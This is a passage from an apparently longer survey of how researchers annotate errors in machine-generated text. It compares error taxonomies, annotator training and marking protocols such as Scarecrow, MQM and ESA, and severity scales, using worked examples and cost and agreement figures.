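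Their examples all refer to a short text about vaccines. According to this text, the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. To produce it, scientists had to sequence the DNA of Ebola, identify possible vaccines and run successful trials. Scientists say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year, although trials have started.

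| Type | What is wrong | Example from a faulty summary |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine |
| Entity | A main participant or its attributes | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 |
| Coreference | A pronoun refers to the wrong thing or to nothing | "They say", with nobody for "they" to refer to |
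| Discourse Link | The order or logic connecting statements | Scientists run trials and then sequence the DNA |
| Out of Article | Information that the article does not contain | China has started COVID-19 vaccine trials |
| Grammatical | Grammar so bad that the meaning is lost | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" |

The statement about China may well be true, but Pagnoni and colleagues count it as an error because the article doesn't support it. Thomson and Reiter would have accepted it if it was correct. Pagnoni and colleagues also include Grammatical in their list of factual errors, because nobody can verify a sentence without a clear meaning. They don't count minor slips of grammar.

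Their annotators label whole sentences, so this is not strictly span annotation. An annotator first decides whether a sentence is factual and, if it isn't, chooses the types of error in it. Annotators could apply the same types to spans, but they would then have to decide which words to highlight when the error is a faulty link between two sentences.

Neither Pagnoni and colleagues nor Thomson and Reiter include an Omission type. A summary leaves out most of the article by design, and a game report leaves out most of the statistics. To mark an omission, an annotator would have to judge which facts were important enough to include, and annotators could reasonably disagree. Comparing a text with its source is therefore enough to define Addition, but Omission also requires an expectation that the text will cover everything in the source.

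A list based on theory can include types that hardly ever occur. *FRSUM* (2022), a study of a method for making summaries more faithful, reuses the seven types but merges Coreference, Discourse Link and Grammatical into one because they seldom appear in generated summaries. But Pagnoni and colleagues found that Coreference was one of the two most frequent types in a collection of CNN and Daily Mail summaries that averaged three sentences each. They found no coreference or discourse errors in a second collection, of single-sentence summaries. A researcher who dropped the rare types after studying only the second collection would have had no label for a common error in the first.

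### Style

Fluent prose can have none of these errors and still be bad, and annotators have no source or record to compare it with. Two groups of researchers built error lists by asking experienced people what bothers them in such prose.

Shaib and colleagues read their 19 experts' definitions of "slop", adding codes (labels) until no new ones turned up. This gave them fifteen codes, and they merged those with overlapping meanings. Vagueness, for instance, became part of Density. Five professional copy-editors tried out the list on the same ten news articles and ten short answers, then met to discuss the results. Most of their disagreements were about terminology and whether to label every fault or only the most obvious, rather than which words were at fault. The final list has seven codes.

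| Code | What it covers | Experts who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Too little substance for the length | 5 |
| Relevance | Content that does not fit the task or prompt | 9 |
| Factuality | Inaccurate, invented or fallacious claims | 7 |
| Bias | A slanted view, or no point of view where the text needs one | 2 |
| Structure | Repeated text and formulaic sentence patterns | Repetition 7, templates 2 |
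| Coherence | Poor sentence structure or organisation | 6 |
| Tone | Unnatural, wordy, needlessly complex or unsuitable language | Fluency 4, verbosity 5, word complexity 1, tone 3 |

The experts were asked about the word "slop", which only 11 of the 19 had come across as a term for AI-generated content. The others may have been describing what they would expect slop to be. The list also had no minimum number of mentions for inclusion, so Bias, with two, has the same standing as Relevance, with nine.

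Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, built their error categories from writers' edits. Eight writers with training in creative writing each edited 25 paragraphs of fiction or creative non-fiction by language models. They highlighted whatever seemed wrong, rewrote it and named the problem in their own words. They made roughly 1,600 edits and used 50 different labels, many of which meant the same thing. For example, one writer used "Show don't tell" for what another called "Unnecessary because implied". Two of the researchers independently sorted the labels into groups, settled the differences by discussion, and kept a category only if at least four writers had used its labels.

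The first of their seven categories is Cliché, for phrases and ideas that have lost their effect through overuse. Unnecessary or Redundant Exposition covers repetition and statements of the obvious, which one writer called "fluff". Purple Prose covers ornate writing that draws attention to itself. Poor Sentence Structure includes run-on sentences and missing transitions. Lack of Specificity and Detail covers writing too general for the reader to picture anything. Awkward Word Choice and Phrasing covers unclear pronouns, ill-fitting words and habits such as writing "seemed to amplify" when "amplified" is meant. The last category is Tense Inconsistency.

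Chakrabarty and colleagues told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language, and to prefer simplicity and subtext. All eight writers still complained of clichés, and six complained of ornate or overwritten prose.

The two lists cover many of the same problems under different headings. Shaib and colleagues put repetition under Structure, while Chakrabarty and colleagues put it under Redundant Exposition. Run-on sentences come under Coherence in the first list and Poor Sentence Structure in the second, and vague writing comes under Density in the first and Lack of Specificity in the second. The main difference is that Chakrabarty and colleagues have no type for false or irrelevant statements. This suits their material, which was mostly fiction, but it would be a serious gap in a list for news.

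Writers can also use Lack of Specificity to mark missing content. They highlight the thin passage and add detail, so these edits usually make the text longer. Sachdeva and colleagues' experts handled incomplete answers similarly. The method works for a vague description, which has some words to highlight, but not for a scene that is missing entirely.

### Lists from theory and lists from complaints

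Pagnoni and colleagues defined their error types before any annotator saw a summary. The types follow from a single idea, so a new example is fairly easy to classify, but annotators may not understand the idea. Thomson and Reiter's annotators had trouble with referring expressions. Pagnoni and colleagues taught crowd workers much the same concept with plain instructions, examples, a tutorial and a qualification test, so the difficulty may come as much from the training as from the type.

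*Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) collects the reasons people give for identifying a text as AI writing. Many appear to come from Wikipedia editors, since they cite Wikipedia shortcuts such as WP:AIWORDS. One group, on quality, contains 39 different complaints. "Florid prose", "flowery" and "overuse of descriptive language" are probably the same complaint, while "weird prose" and "tone" could mean almost anything. Another eight, such as "LLM-like language", go into a group called Circular and only restate the judgement that the text looks machine-written. Somebody would have to merge and define all these complaints before an annotator could do much with them.

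The list therefore depends heavily on who made the complaints and who merged them. The writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study all came from creative writing programmes, where "show, don't tell" is standard advice, but someone following a service manual would rather be told things directly. Scarecrow falls between the two approaches because it used both a draft list and pilot rounds.

Researchers usually test an error list by counting how often annotators choose Other. Chakrabarty and colleagues had 18 writers apply the seven categories to 1,057 paragraphs, and the writers chose Other for only 10 of 8,035 edits. Pagnoni and colleagues found that Other made up about 1% of errors and concluded that their list was complete. A low count may mean that the list covers everything, or that annotators have put awkward cases into the nearest available type. In Thomson and Reiter's pilots, some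 annotators used Other extensively, even for errors that the researchers thought fitted another type. Thomson and Reiter then told annotators to use it only if absolutely necessary, and in the main study it accounted for 3 of 418 errors.

### One passage under three lists

Thomson and Reiter illustrate their method with a short report on a Memphis Grizzlies win over the Phoenix Suns. They assembled the report from the output of several systems, with some adjustments, and found twelve errors in it. The table shows five of the passages they marked and two problems they did not. The third column gives their labels, and the last two apply the definitions from the other lists, using the statistics of that one game in place of the article.

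| Words at issue | Problem | Thomson and Reiter | Pagnoni and colleagues | Shaib and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Grizzlies "out-scored the Suns 59-42" in the first half | The Suns led 52-46 | One Incorrect word, two Incorrect numbers | Entity | Factuality |
| Marc Gasol's 18 points, "leading the Grizzlies" | Mike Conley scored 24 | Incorrect word | Entity | Factuality |
| "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" | Thomas played for the Suns | Context error | Discourse Link | Factuality or Coherence |
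| Thomas is "averaging 19 points" | The annotators' data sources have no average for that point in the season | Not checkable | Out of Article | Factuality or no mark |
| The next game is "against the Boston Celtics" | It was against the Sacramento Kings | Incorrect named entity | Out of Article | Factuality |
| A comma joins the two statements about Thomas | They should be separate sentences | No mark | No mark | Coherence |
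| Conley does not appear | He was the team's top scorer | No mark | No mark | No mark |

Thomson and Reiter's labels are the most useful for correcting the report, since each one marks a particular word or number and comes with the right answer. Pagnoni and colleagues' labels are better for finding out where an error came from. Their Out of Article label covers both the season average and the next opponent, because neither was in the game's statistics and the system must have made both up. That label would still apply if the system had correctly guessed that the next opponent was the Kings, but Thomson and Reiter would have had no error to mark there.

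Under the slop codes, almost every factual problem gets the same label, and an annotator who knew nothing about the game would probably miss most of these problems. Only the slop codes have a type for the comma, because Thomson and Reiter were looking for inaccuracies and Pagnoni and colleagues accept minor grammatical slips. A copy-editor might also mark the game report for low Density or a formulaic Structure if it is one of hundreds that all begin with the score.

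None of the three lists has an error type for a game report that leaves out the winning team's top scorer, though a sports editor would surely object to it. An annotator could use Omission only if someone had first decided what every game report must include.

### The search for a common list

Huidrom and Belz (2022) set out to build an error list for text generated from data and hoped to base it on the error types that earlier researchers had in common. In *A Survey of Error Annotation Schemes for Human and Machine Generated Text*, they examined 22 papers, half about machine-written text and half about human writing, such as essays by language learners. The lists in these papers had anywhere from 4 to 39 error types by their count, and there was little agreement between them.

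Half of the papers Huidrom and Belz reviewed named error types without defining them. In the rest, authors often used different names for the same fault or the same name for different faults. Only two papers had compatible definitions, and those had the same first author. Depending on the paper, content in the output that has no counterpart in the input might be called a hallucination, an addition, an insertion, extra words or unnecessary information. The last name can be confusing because Chakrabarty and colleagues call exposition unnecessary when the reader could have worked it out from the text, which is nearly the opposite of an invented fact.

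"Fluency" means different things in different error lists. In MQM, it covers whether the language is well formed, including spelling and punctuation. Shaib and colleagues' copy-editors had to decide whether it meant correct grammar or natural-sounding language, and the final list uses the second meaning. A grammatical but stilted sentence would therefore have a Fluency problem in their list, while an MQM annotator would probably mark it as Awkward, under Style.

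Huidrom and Belz had difficulty classifying the error types in 12 of the 22 papers as either accuracy or fluency errors. A wrong pronoun, for example, could be a grammatical mistake or a false statement about who did something. Nine of those 12 papers were about human writing.

Their sample probably makes the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is for model-written text, because it mixes lists for very different tasks, such as checking Russian verb endings and evaluating summaries. They found papers mainly by searching for "error taxonomy" and "error type annotation", and the sample omits Scarecrow, the list by Thomson and Reiter, and the one by Pagnoni and colleagues. Those three also disagree with each other, so adding them would be unlikely to have produced a consensus.

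The papers did share a few broad types of content error: adding information, leaving it out, replacing it with a wrong version, and repeating it. In the thesis *Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation*, Huidrom (2025) developed these shared types into a "consensus taxonomy" that distinguishes omission, addition and substitution. It has two versions, one that merges the earlier types as little as possible and one that merges them as much as possible. In an example of the second version, marks in the input data are linked to marks in the output text to show which fact each error concerns. Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024), in *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, used a taxonomy of content errors to mark word spans in the output of 15 systems, from rule-based programs to large language models.

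These three error types give researchers a practical shared vocabulary for text that should match an input. They don't cover clichés, run-on sentences or a description of a toaster larger than a person, because all three depend on comparing the output with the input. Even when the types do apply, they are so broad that annotators can more easily agree on the type of error than on the number of errors. The sentence about Lou Williams contains only substitutions, but an annotator still has to decide whether it has one wrong name or two wrong figures.

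## How annotators are trained and how they mark a text

Two annotators who agree that a sentence is wrong can still mark it differently. One may highlight a word and the other the whole sentence, or one may make one mark where the other makes three. Researchers try to prevent this with a protocol that sets who annotates, how they train and what rules they follow. Scarecrow, MQM and ESA each have one. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, July 2026) added a fourth, a revision of ESA in which annotators see several translations at once.

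| | Scarecrow | MQM, as Freitag and colleagues ran it | ESA | Contrastive ESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Crowd workers | Professional translators | Translators or bilingual speakers | Professional translators |
| Preparation | Paid course and test | Short instructions | Guidelines and tutorial | Guidelines and tutorial |
| Error types | Ten | Full list | None | None |
| Most marks per text | No limit | Five per segment | No limit | No limit |
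| Missing content | No provision | Mark in the source | Mark on a special tag | Mark on a special tag |
| Score from the annotator | None | None | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100, in steps of five |

### A course for crowd workers

Dou and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each of them $40 to take a course that was also a test. In ten exercises, worth 5 points each, workers read about an error type and then had to find an error of that type in a short text. In ten multiple-choice questions, worth 3 points each, they had to identify the error type of a highlighted span. The last task, worth 20 points, was to annotate a whole paragraph with the real tool. Workers needed 90 points out of 100 to pass.

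The test was stricter about classifying errors than about finding them. A worker who chose the wrong error type in four multiple-choice questions would fail, but one who marked only five of the seven errors in the answer key for the last task got full points. In pilot studies, most of the errors that workers marked were real, but each worker had only a low to moderate chance of noticing any given error. Dou and colleagues therefore had ten workers annotate each paragraph.

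Workers must write an explanation for each mark, but there are no strict rules for it, and "Needs end quotation marks" is enough. This requirement probably discourages careless marks, though it may also discourage workers from marking a problem they sense but can't explain.

Dou and colleagues paid $3.50 per annotation so that workers would earn at least $15 an hour. That allows 14 minutes per paragraph, but the median annotation took 212 seconds, which works out to about $59 an hour. They note that other researchers need not pay as much. Ten annotations of one paragraph cost $35, and the full set of about 13,000 cost roughly $46,000, not counting the course.

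### Professional translators with few instructions

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues hired six professional translators for each of two language pairs, English to German and Chinese to English. All were native speakers of the target language with experience assessing translations, so the instructions were short. The researchers deliberately left subtle cases to the translators' judgement, such as whether a German translation should keep "1 inch" as "1 Zoll" or convert it to 2.54 cm.

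The translators saw each segment within its document, read the segments in order and could go back to revise their marks. They were to mark a phrase that was unacceptable in the document even if it would be acceptable elsewhere, but not one that looked questionable only out of context.

Each document had ten translations, some by people. Three translators worked on each document, and each annotated all ten translations in random order, without knowing which system or person had produced them. Freitag and colleagues rotated through all twenty possible groups of three so that no group's strictness would affect one set of documents more than another. Each translator annotated about 7,000 segments for English to German, or about 10,000 for Chinese to English.

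### Marks first, then a score

Kocmi and colleagues designed ESA to work without MQM specialists, who can cost twice as much as ordinary translators. An annotator highlights each error, clicks again to raise it from minor to major, and then scores the segment with a slider.

Annotators start with a tutorial and cannot continue until they have completed every item correctly. Several items use a German sentence that means "The dog ran outside." If the translation says "walked", the annotator must mark that word as a minor error and set the score slider to 80%. If it says that the dog "stayed inside", the error is major and the score is 20%. In another item, the translation is accurate but unnatural, and the annotator must mark nothing and give it about 70%. Annotators therefore learn that a translation can lose points for faults they have not marked.

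Kocmi and colleagues also hid attention checks among the real segments by replacing part of a translation with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." Each annotator saw both the damaged and the original version. Annotators using ESA scored the original higher in 86% of cases, compared with 78% for a group using MQM on the same texts.

In this comparison, annotators took a median of 29 seconds per segment with ESA and 38 with MQM. These times are approximate because annotators took breaks of a few minutes to several hours. The MQM group also earned twice the hourly wage, so a segment cost well under half as much with ESA. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional annotators used ESA for all but two of that year's language pairs.

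### Several translations on one screen

With ESA, annotators see one translation at a time, so they may have to read the same source document again for every system. In contrastive ESA, they see several translations of a document side by side, mark the errors in each and score each one separately. They can also return to earlier screens and change their answers.

Zouhar and colleagues also changed the scale. Scores go up in steps of five and are grouped into five bands, each with a description that includes the editing needed. A translation at 85 or above needs little or no proofreading, one between 45 and 60 is usable only after substantial revision, and one at 20 or below needs complete retranslation.

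They tested the two changes separately, with professional translators annotating English to Japanese translations of 97 segments. The first experiment compared the old ESA with the new guidelines and scale, both with one translation on the screen. The average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points to 13.4. The new version was slower, at 167 seconds per segment against 151, perhaps because annotators marked more errors (3.5 per segment against 2.8). The stability of the system rankings, meaning how closely the ranking from part of the data matches the ranking from all of it, was practically the same (0.962 for the new version and 0.964 for the old), although Zouhar and colleagues say that the new version gave more stable rankings.

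The second experiment used the new guidelines throughout, with other annotators and ten systems, and varied the number of translations on the screen.

| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Errors marked per segment | Gap between two annotators, in points | Gap when one annotator scores the same text twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
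| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations, which took 31% less time per segment than showing one and had the smallest gap between annotators. They describe this as a saving over standard ESA, but they measured it against the new version with one translation, which was slower than standard ESA in the first experiment. Combining the two results would put the saving closer to a quarter. With three translations instead of one, the time per segment fell from 81 seconds to 43 for news but stayed the same for social media posts.

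Annotators also marked fewer errors when they saw more than one translation. This is surprising because one argument for the design is that spotting a mistake in one translation helps annotators find it in the next. They may have been less thorough or made fewer unjustified marks, but the experiment had no answer key to show which.

Koehn and Monz's judges had also seen translations side by side, and had tended to use their scores to rank them. Zouhar and colleagues looked for a similar effect and found a small one. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the screen. Some systems' scores differed by less than that, but the systems shown alongside each one were chosen at random, which should spread the effect fairly evenly.

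WMT (2026) adopted contrastive ESA for this year's evaluation, showing annotators three translations per screen with the document visible. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 383 annotators marked 561,481 error spans in the resulting data.

### Where one error ends and the next begins

Scarecrow workers must mark the smallest span that contains the problem. This matters because Dou and colleagues mainly measure span coverage, the share of a text's tokens inside marked spans. Without the rule, a worker who highlighted whole sentences would seem to have found much more bad text than one who highlighted single words.

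Still, the smallest span is not always obvious. Dou and colleagues mark all five words of "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau", although changing "Japanese" to "Canadian" would correct the statement. In the passage about wildfires in 2021 and their effects in 2017, they mark only "2017". The first span is five times as long as the second, but the error doesn't seem five times as serious.

The Scarecrow tool also snaps each highlight to word boundaries, so two workers who drag the mouse slightly differently across "emoticons" produce the same span. But workers cannot mark anything smaller than a word. A missing period, such as the one a worker reported after "video", can only be marked on a neighbouring word.

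Selecting whole words is faster, but Kocmi and colleagues let annotators highlight single characters, mainly because Chinese, Japanese and Korean texts do not put spaces between words. They tell annotators that marking a rough area is good enough, so the exact edges of an ESA span don't mean much. When comparing annotations, they count two spans as matching if the spans share even one character.

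Rules about splitting errors affect the counts more directly. Freitag and colleagues ask for two marks if a sentence has two mistranslated words. But one mistake can also affect two separate words. In an example from Kocmi and colleagues, the German translation of "entered the burrata dimension" uses a verb for entering data. The verb has two parts at different places in the sentence, both wrong, and the annotator marked each one, so a count of marks would treat this as two errors. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that annotators could save time by not marking the same grammatical problem more than once.

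Overlapping marks can make span coverage exceed 100%. If a Scarecrow worker marks a whole paragraph as both Off-Prompt and Incoherent, the paragraph's coverage is 200%. This can't happen under Freitag and colleagues' rules, because annotators record only one error for any stretch of text.

Freitag and colleagues limited the number of marks to five per segment to keep long segments from having too much influence. If a segment has more errors, the annotator marks the five most severe. Minor errors in bad segments are therefore the first to go unmarked, so a comparison of punctuation mistakes, for example, would make the worst systems look better than they are. The cap also makes segment length matter, because two sentences with four errors each would get eight marks as separate segments but only five as a single one.

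### Missing words and unchecked facts

When a translation leaves something out, Freitag and colleagues' annotators mark the omitted words in the source, which records what is missing. Kocmi and colleagues add the word "[MISSING]" to the end of every translation, and their annotators mark that word instead. They did this so the protocol would also work for audio and video, which may have no source text to highlight. The mark has a severity but does not show what is missing or where it belonged.

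Marks for missing text can also distort measurements of span length. Kanojia and colleagues found that 12.7% of the spans in the WMT 2026 data are zero-width insertion markers, which presumably show where something is missing. The share was 7.9% for translations that people wrote from scratch and 19.7% for machine translations that people had corrected. A measure based on span length would ignore these markers, so Kanojia and colleagues warn against comparing span lengths directly across systems.

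Scarecrow has no way to mark missing text. It saves time by forbidding workers to look up facts. They took a median of three and a half minutes to read a paragraph, make about three marks and explain them, which would be difficult if they also had to research each name and figure. The labels therefore depend on what each worker knows, but with ten workers, someone is more likely to recognise a false statement, at least about well-known facts.

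### What crowd workers and experts cost and see

Crowd workers are not necessarily cheaper. Freitag and colleagues, summarizing the official MQM guidelines, give a cost of about $1 per segment for three annotators, though it can vary greatly. Ten Scarecrow annotations cost $35. A Scarecrow paragraph is longer than most of the segments Freitag and colleagues used, and its annotators have to write explanations, but much of the difference comes from generous pay and from needing ten people to find errors that any one of them would miss.

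Careful reading may take up much of the annotation time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose the better of two long model responses. When they also marked the spans they liked and disliked and explained why, they took 455 seconds, only 9% longer.

Freitag and colleagues' study gives a fairly direct comparison of what crowd workers and professional translators notice. Both groups rated the same translations from 0 to 6, without marking errors. For English to German, the professionals' average scores for the ten systems and human translators ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, while the crowd's ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31. The professionals ranked all the human translations above the machine translations in both language pairs. For Chinese to English, the crowd ranked one human translation second and the other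 seventh.

One of the German translations was a deliberately free paraphrase. The professionals ranked it above every machine translation, but the crowd ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check against the source. The comparison is imperfect because each segment had three professional ratings but only one from the crowd, and it tested ratings rather than marks. Marking might have helped the crowd, because a worker who objected to a free translation would have had to point to something wrong in it.

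Experts wouldn't necessarily do better than crowd workers at Scarecrow's task, which requires only English and common sense. Other tasks require more specific knowledge. *JuICE* (2026), a study of cultural and linguistic errors in model responses, recruited people who had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three researchers on the project marked the errors themselves because they considered the task too complex for crowd workers. They knew the subject well but had more of a stake in the results than outside annotators would have had.

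Qualifications alone don't determine how many errors people mark. Kocmi and colleagues' MQM specialists marked 0.53 errors per segment in translations where an earlier group of MQM annotators had marked 3.37. The two groups used different tools and saw the texts in a different order, but the sixfold difference suggests they also disagreed widely about what was worth marking.

### Decisions to make before the first annotation

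Organizers must first decide what the text is supposed to do, because annotators can only mark departures from that. For its 2026 translation task, WMT (2026) gave systems instructions such as using a formal tone or producing valid JSON, and announced that ignoring them would count as a translation error. For videos, systems received a computer-generated transcript that contained mistakes, but annotators were to judge the translations against the video itself. Developers needed to know this in advance, because a system that faithfully translated a mistake in the transcript would lose points.

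Researchers also have to choose the size of a segment. In the WMT 2026 data, a spoken document is a single segment, whereas a software document can have up to 37. When Kanojia and colleagues averaged the scores over segments, their own submission ranked thirteenth of 44 systems. When they averaged within each document first, it ranked twentieth, because spoken documents, its weakest area, then counted for much more. A researcher who chooses how to average after seeing the scores can pick the more flattering result.

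The budget has to cover both the number of texts and the number of annotators per text. If the goal is to find as many errors as possible in each text, it makes sense to pay several people to read it. Dou and colleagues used ten annotators per text and aimed for at least 500 annotations, or about 50 paragraphs, for each model setting they compared. If the goal is to rank systems, it can be better to spread the work over more texts. Freitag and colleagues estimated that, at one rating per segment, 951 ratings for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English would have come close to reproducing their full ranking. They recommend rating three consecutive sentences per document, using the same sentences for every system and, if possible, the same annotators.

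When several people annotate a text, some errors will be marked by only one of them. Checking these marks takes time, so the choice of how to handle them also affects the budget. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) used two independent annotations of each segment. *JuICE* added a second stage in which each annotator reviewed the other's marks, and kept a mark only if both agreed it was an error. This rule removes many unjustified marks, but it can also remove a real error that only one of the two annotators understands.

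Finally, someone should read the texts before the annotators do. Dou and colleagues took their human-written paragraphs from web pages, and some had links to other articles or advertisements in the middle. Workers readily marked these as errors, although the journalists had not written them.

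## Severity scales

After marking a span, an annotator rates the error's severity. Schemes define their levels so differently that the same rating can mean different things in different schemes.

| Scheme | Level | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Scarecrow | 1 | "Almost no impact on quality; just a small problem" |
| Scarecrow | 2 | "Understandable, but difficult; what's written is still comprehensible, but there's clearly an issue" |
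| Scarecrow | 3 | "Very difficult to understand; the error almost completely ruins the text" |
| MQM | Neutral | Problems or changes "that don't count as errors", such as a reviewer's preferred style |
| MQM | Minor | No "loss of meaning" and no risk of misleading the reader, but noticeable, or bad for "stylistic quality, fluency or clarity", or makes the content "less appealing" |
| MQM | Major | May "confuse or mislead the reader", through a "significant change in meaning" or by appearing in "a visible or important part of the content" |
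| MQM | Critical | Worse than Major, and "disproportionately harmful for a particular application" |
| ESA | Minor | "Style/grammar/lexical choice could be better/more natural" |
| ESA | Major | "Seriously changed meaning, difficult to read, decreases usability" |

The MQM wording comes from Freitag and colleagues, who summarise the official guidelines. These recommend four levels: none, minor, major and critical. Freitag and colleagues used only the first three and explain why they left out critical. *Preliminary Stage*, part of an online MQM tutorial, also has four levels but calls the top one "severe".

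### What the levels measure

Scarecrow's levels mainly describe how hard a passage is to understand, while the translation scales give more weight to changes of meaning. A sentence can be clear and still be badly wrong, or even dangerous if it is an instruction that has lost its "not". "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau" is easy to read, so a Scarecrow worker who follows the wording closely would have to choose level 1, unless the worker feels that a false statement ruins the text. If a translator had introduced the same mistake, an MQM annotator would almost certainly choose Major, because it misleads the reader about who governs Japan.

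MQM's definition of Major also covers prominence, so a misspelling could be Major in a headline and Minor in the tenth paragraph. ESA's Major level adds usability, but the definition doesn't specify whether an error must meet all three conditions or just one. Both Major errors in the tutorial by Kocmi and colleagues change the meaning. In one, the dog "stayed inside", and in the other, the dog is missing from the sentence. These examples don't help an annotator grade a passage that is accurate but hard to read.

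Scarecrow has no severity level equivalent to Neutral, which lets an annotator record something without counting it as an error. Scarecrow's annotators can do this by choosing one of the reader issues from its list of types.

### Three examples on three scales

Dou and colleagues train workers with one example of each severity level. In the mildest example, Paul Campbell-Hughes of the University of Aberdeen explains how "she" found colonies of honey bees in Kent. The middle example is the sentence about "positive emoticons in cats". In the most severe, the prompt is about people who curate the best version of themselves online, and the continuation advertises a "Love Match Custom Size Poster" for the reader's high school reunion.

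The translation scales require a source text, so the last two columns apply their definitions as if each example were a translation of a sensible original.

| Example | Scarecrow | MQM | ESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "she" for Paul | 1 | Minor, or Major if readers think someone else found the bees | Minor |
| "emoticons" for "emotions" | 2 | Minor if readers can guess the right word, otherwise Major | Minor or Major |
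| The poster | 3 | Major, as a Non-translation | Major |

"Emoticons" is the hardest to grade. Under ESA, it is Minor as a poor lexical choice but Major because it changes what the student claims to have discovered. Scarecrow's middle level suits it. The poster gets the highest severity on every scale, although most of its phrases are easy enough to follow. Its main fault is that it is unrelated to the prompt, which Scarecrow's definition of level 3 covers only under "ruins the text".

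### Why severity is separate from error type

Freitag and colleagues had annotators choose each error's severity independently of its type, rather than giving each type a fixed severity. In the English to German translations, annotators rated 27.2% of Mistranslations as Major, compared with 4.7% of Grammar errors and 0.2% of Punctuation errors. Type is therefore a good clue to severity, but a rule that made every Mistranslation Major would have differed from the annotators' ratings nearly three quarters of the time. A rule that made all Punctuation errors Minor would underrate the occasional comma error that changes a sentence's meaning.

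For Chinese to English, annotators rated 71.5% of Mistranslations as Major, so the first rule would have worked much better there. Across all error types, they rated 12.1% of errors as Major for English to German and 46.7% for Chinese to English. Freitag and colleagues consider Chinese to English the harder task, which may explain much of the gap. But different translators annotated each language pair, and one group may have been stricter.

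### The dispute over Critical

Freitag and colleagues dropped Critical because its definition often depends on how people will use the translation. They were comparing news translations for no particular client, and they felt that the line between Major and Critical would be highly subjective. They expected annotators to find it easier to separate Major errors, which they describe as true errors, from Minor ones, which they call imperfections, but they don't report testing this.

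*Preliminary Stage* also notes that an error can be critical in one project and minor or neutral in another. It keeps the top severity level because a project manager adapts the scale to each job. For a service manual, the manager could define a critical error as one that might injure a mechanic, which annotators could apply fairly consistently. The organisers of a general news test have no specific reader on whom to base such a definition.

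Freitag and colleagues kept one category for errors worse than an ordinary Major, called non-translation, which covers segments that are garbled or unrelated to the source. These errors are always Major and count for more than any other error in the final score. But a fluent sentence that reverses a safety warning would be marked as an ordinary Major error.

### Nine levels for whole answers

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, June 2026) uses a much finer scale, from 0 to 4 in half steps. The scale applies to a whole response to a factual question, not to a span.

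| Score | Label | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Correct | An accurate and complete answer |
| 0.5 | Trivial imprecision | A date off by one, where it doesn't matter |
| 1.0 | Minor imprecision | A wrong middle name |
| 1.5 | Moderate imprecision with possible misdirection | A wrong claim that might lead to a modestly wrong conclusion |
| 2.0 | Moderate error | The wrong year for a major event |
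| 2.5 | Substantial error | Several wrong claims, or one that is central to the question |
| 3.0 | Major error | An answer built around the wrong person or the wrong law |
| 3.5 | Minor fabrication | A confident invention in one part of the answer |
| 4.0 | Major fabrication | An invented statute, book or court case |

Wang's pilot study reliably distinguished six of the nine levels. The human rater used the half steps (0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5) less often than the whole numbers, and the language models that scored most of the responses used them even less. Some definitions are very close. A rater would probably struggle to tell a wrong claim that is central to the question (2.5) from an answer built around a wrong central claim (3.0).

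Three experts later scored 519 responses. Wang measured their consistency with the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.85 for the average of the three experts and 0.66 for a single expert. For the language models, it was 0.55 for the average of two judges and 0.37 for one. People can therefore use the scale reasonably well, at least if several of them score each response.

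Wang argues that researchers need all nine levels, because merging them changed how 21 language models ranked. The correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five. But the ranking depends on a slope that describes how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises, and merging levels leaves fewer points for fitting it. The result shows that the slope is sensitive to the number of levels, but not that raters can distinguish all nine. Some of the half steps may be averages rather than judgements, because Wang averaged the scores of two model judges when they differed by no more than one point. A 1 and a 2, for example, became 1.5.

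A simpler comparison from the same study needs only two severity levels, divided at a score of 3.0. In one set of scores from the model judges, Gemma-3-4B made errors in 39% of its responses and Qwen3-Next-80B in 59%, but Gemma's responses scored 3.0 or higher about nineteen times as often as Qwen's. A plain error count would have favoured Gemma and missed this difference in severity. The exact ratio is doubtful, because in the pilot the judges flagged about five times as many severe responses as the human rater did.

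The scale also mixes severity with error type, because the top two levels are only for fabrications. A minor fabrication therefore scores higher than a citation of the wrong law, even though the wrong citation could do more harm to someone with a court date. Wang reports that fabrications made up none of the errors scored 0.5 to 1.0 and 39% of those scored 2.0 or higher, and concludes that severe errors differ from mild ones in kind. The scale's definitions guarantee part of that result. Recording type and severity separately would allow a better test of Wang's conclusion.

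### Experts who find the same error

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well professionals agree on serious errors, using a five-level scale from a protocol called RATE. Level 1 covers negligible or arguable errors, levels 2 and 3 are minor, level 4 is major and level 5 is critical. Three professional linguists, whose training included practice in judging severity, independently annotated each of 600 English-to-Russian translations. Popov and colleagues then compared one linguist's marks with those of the other two.

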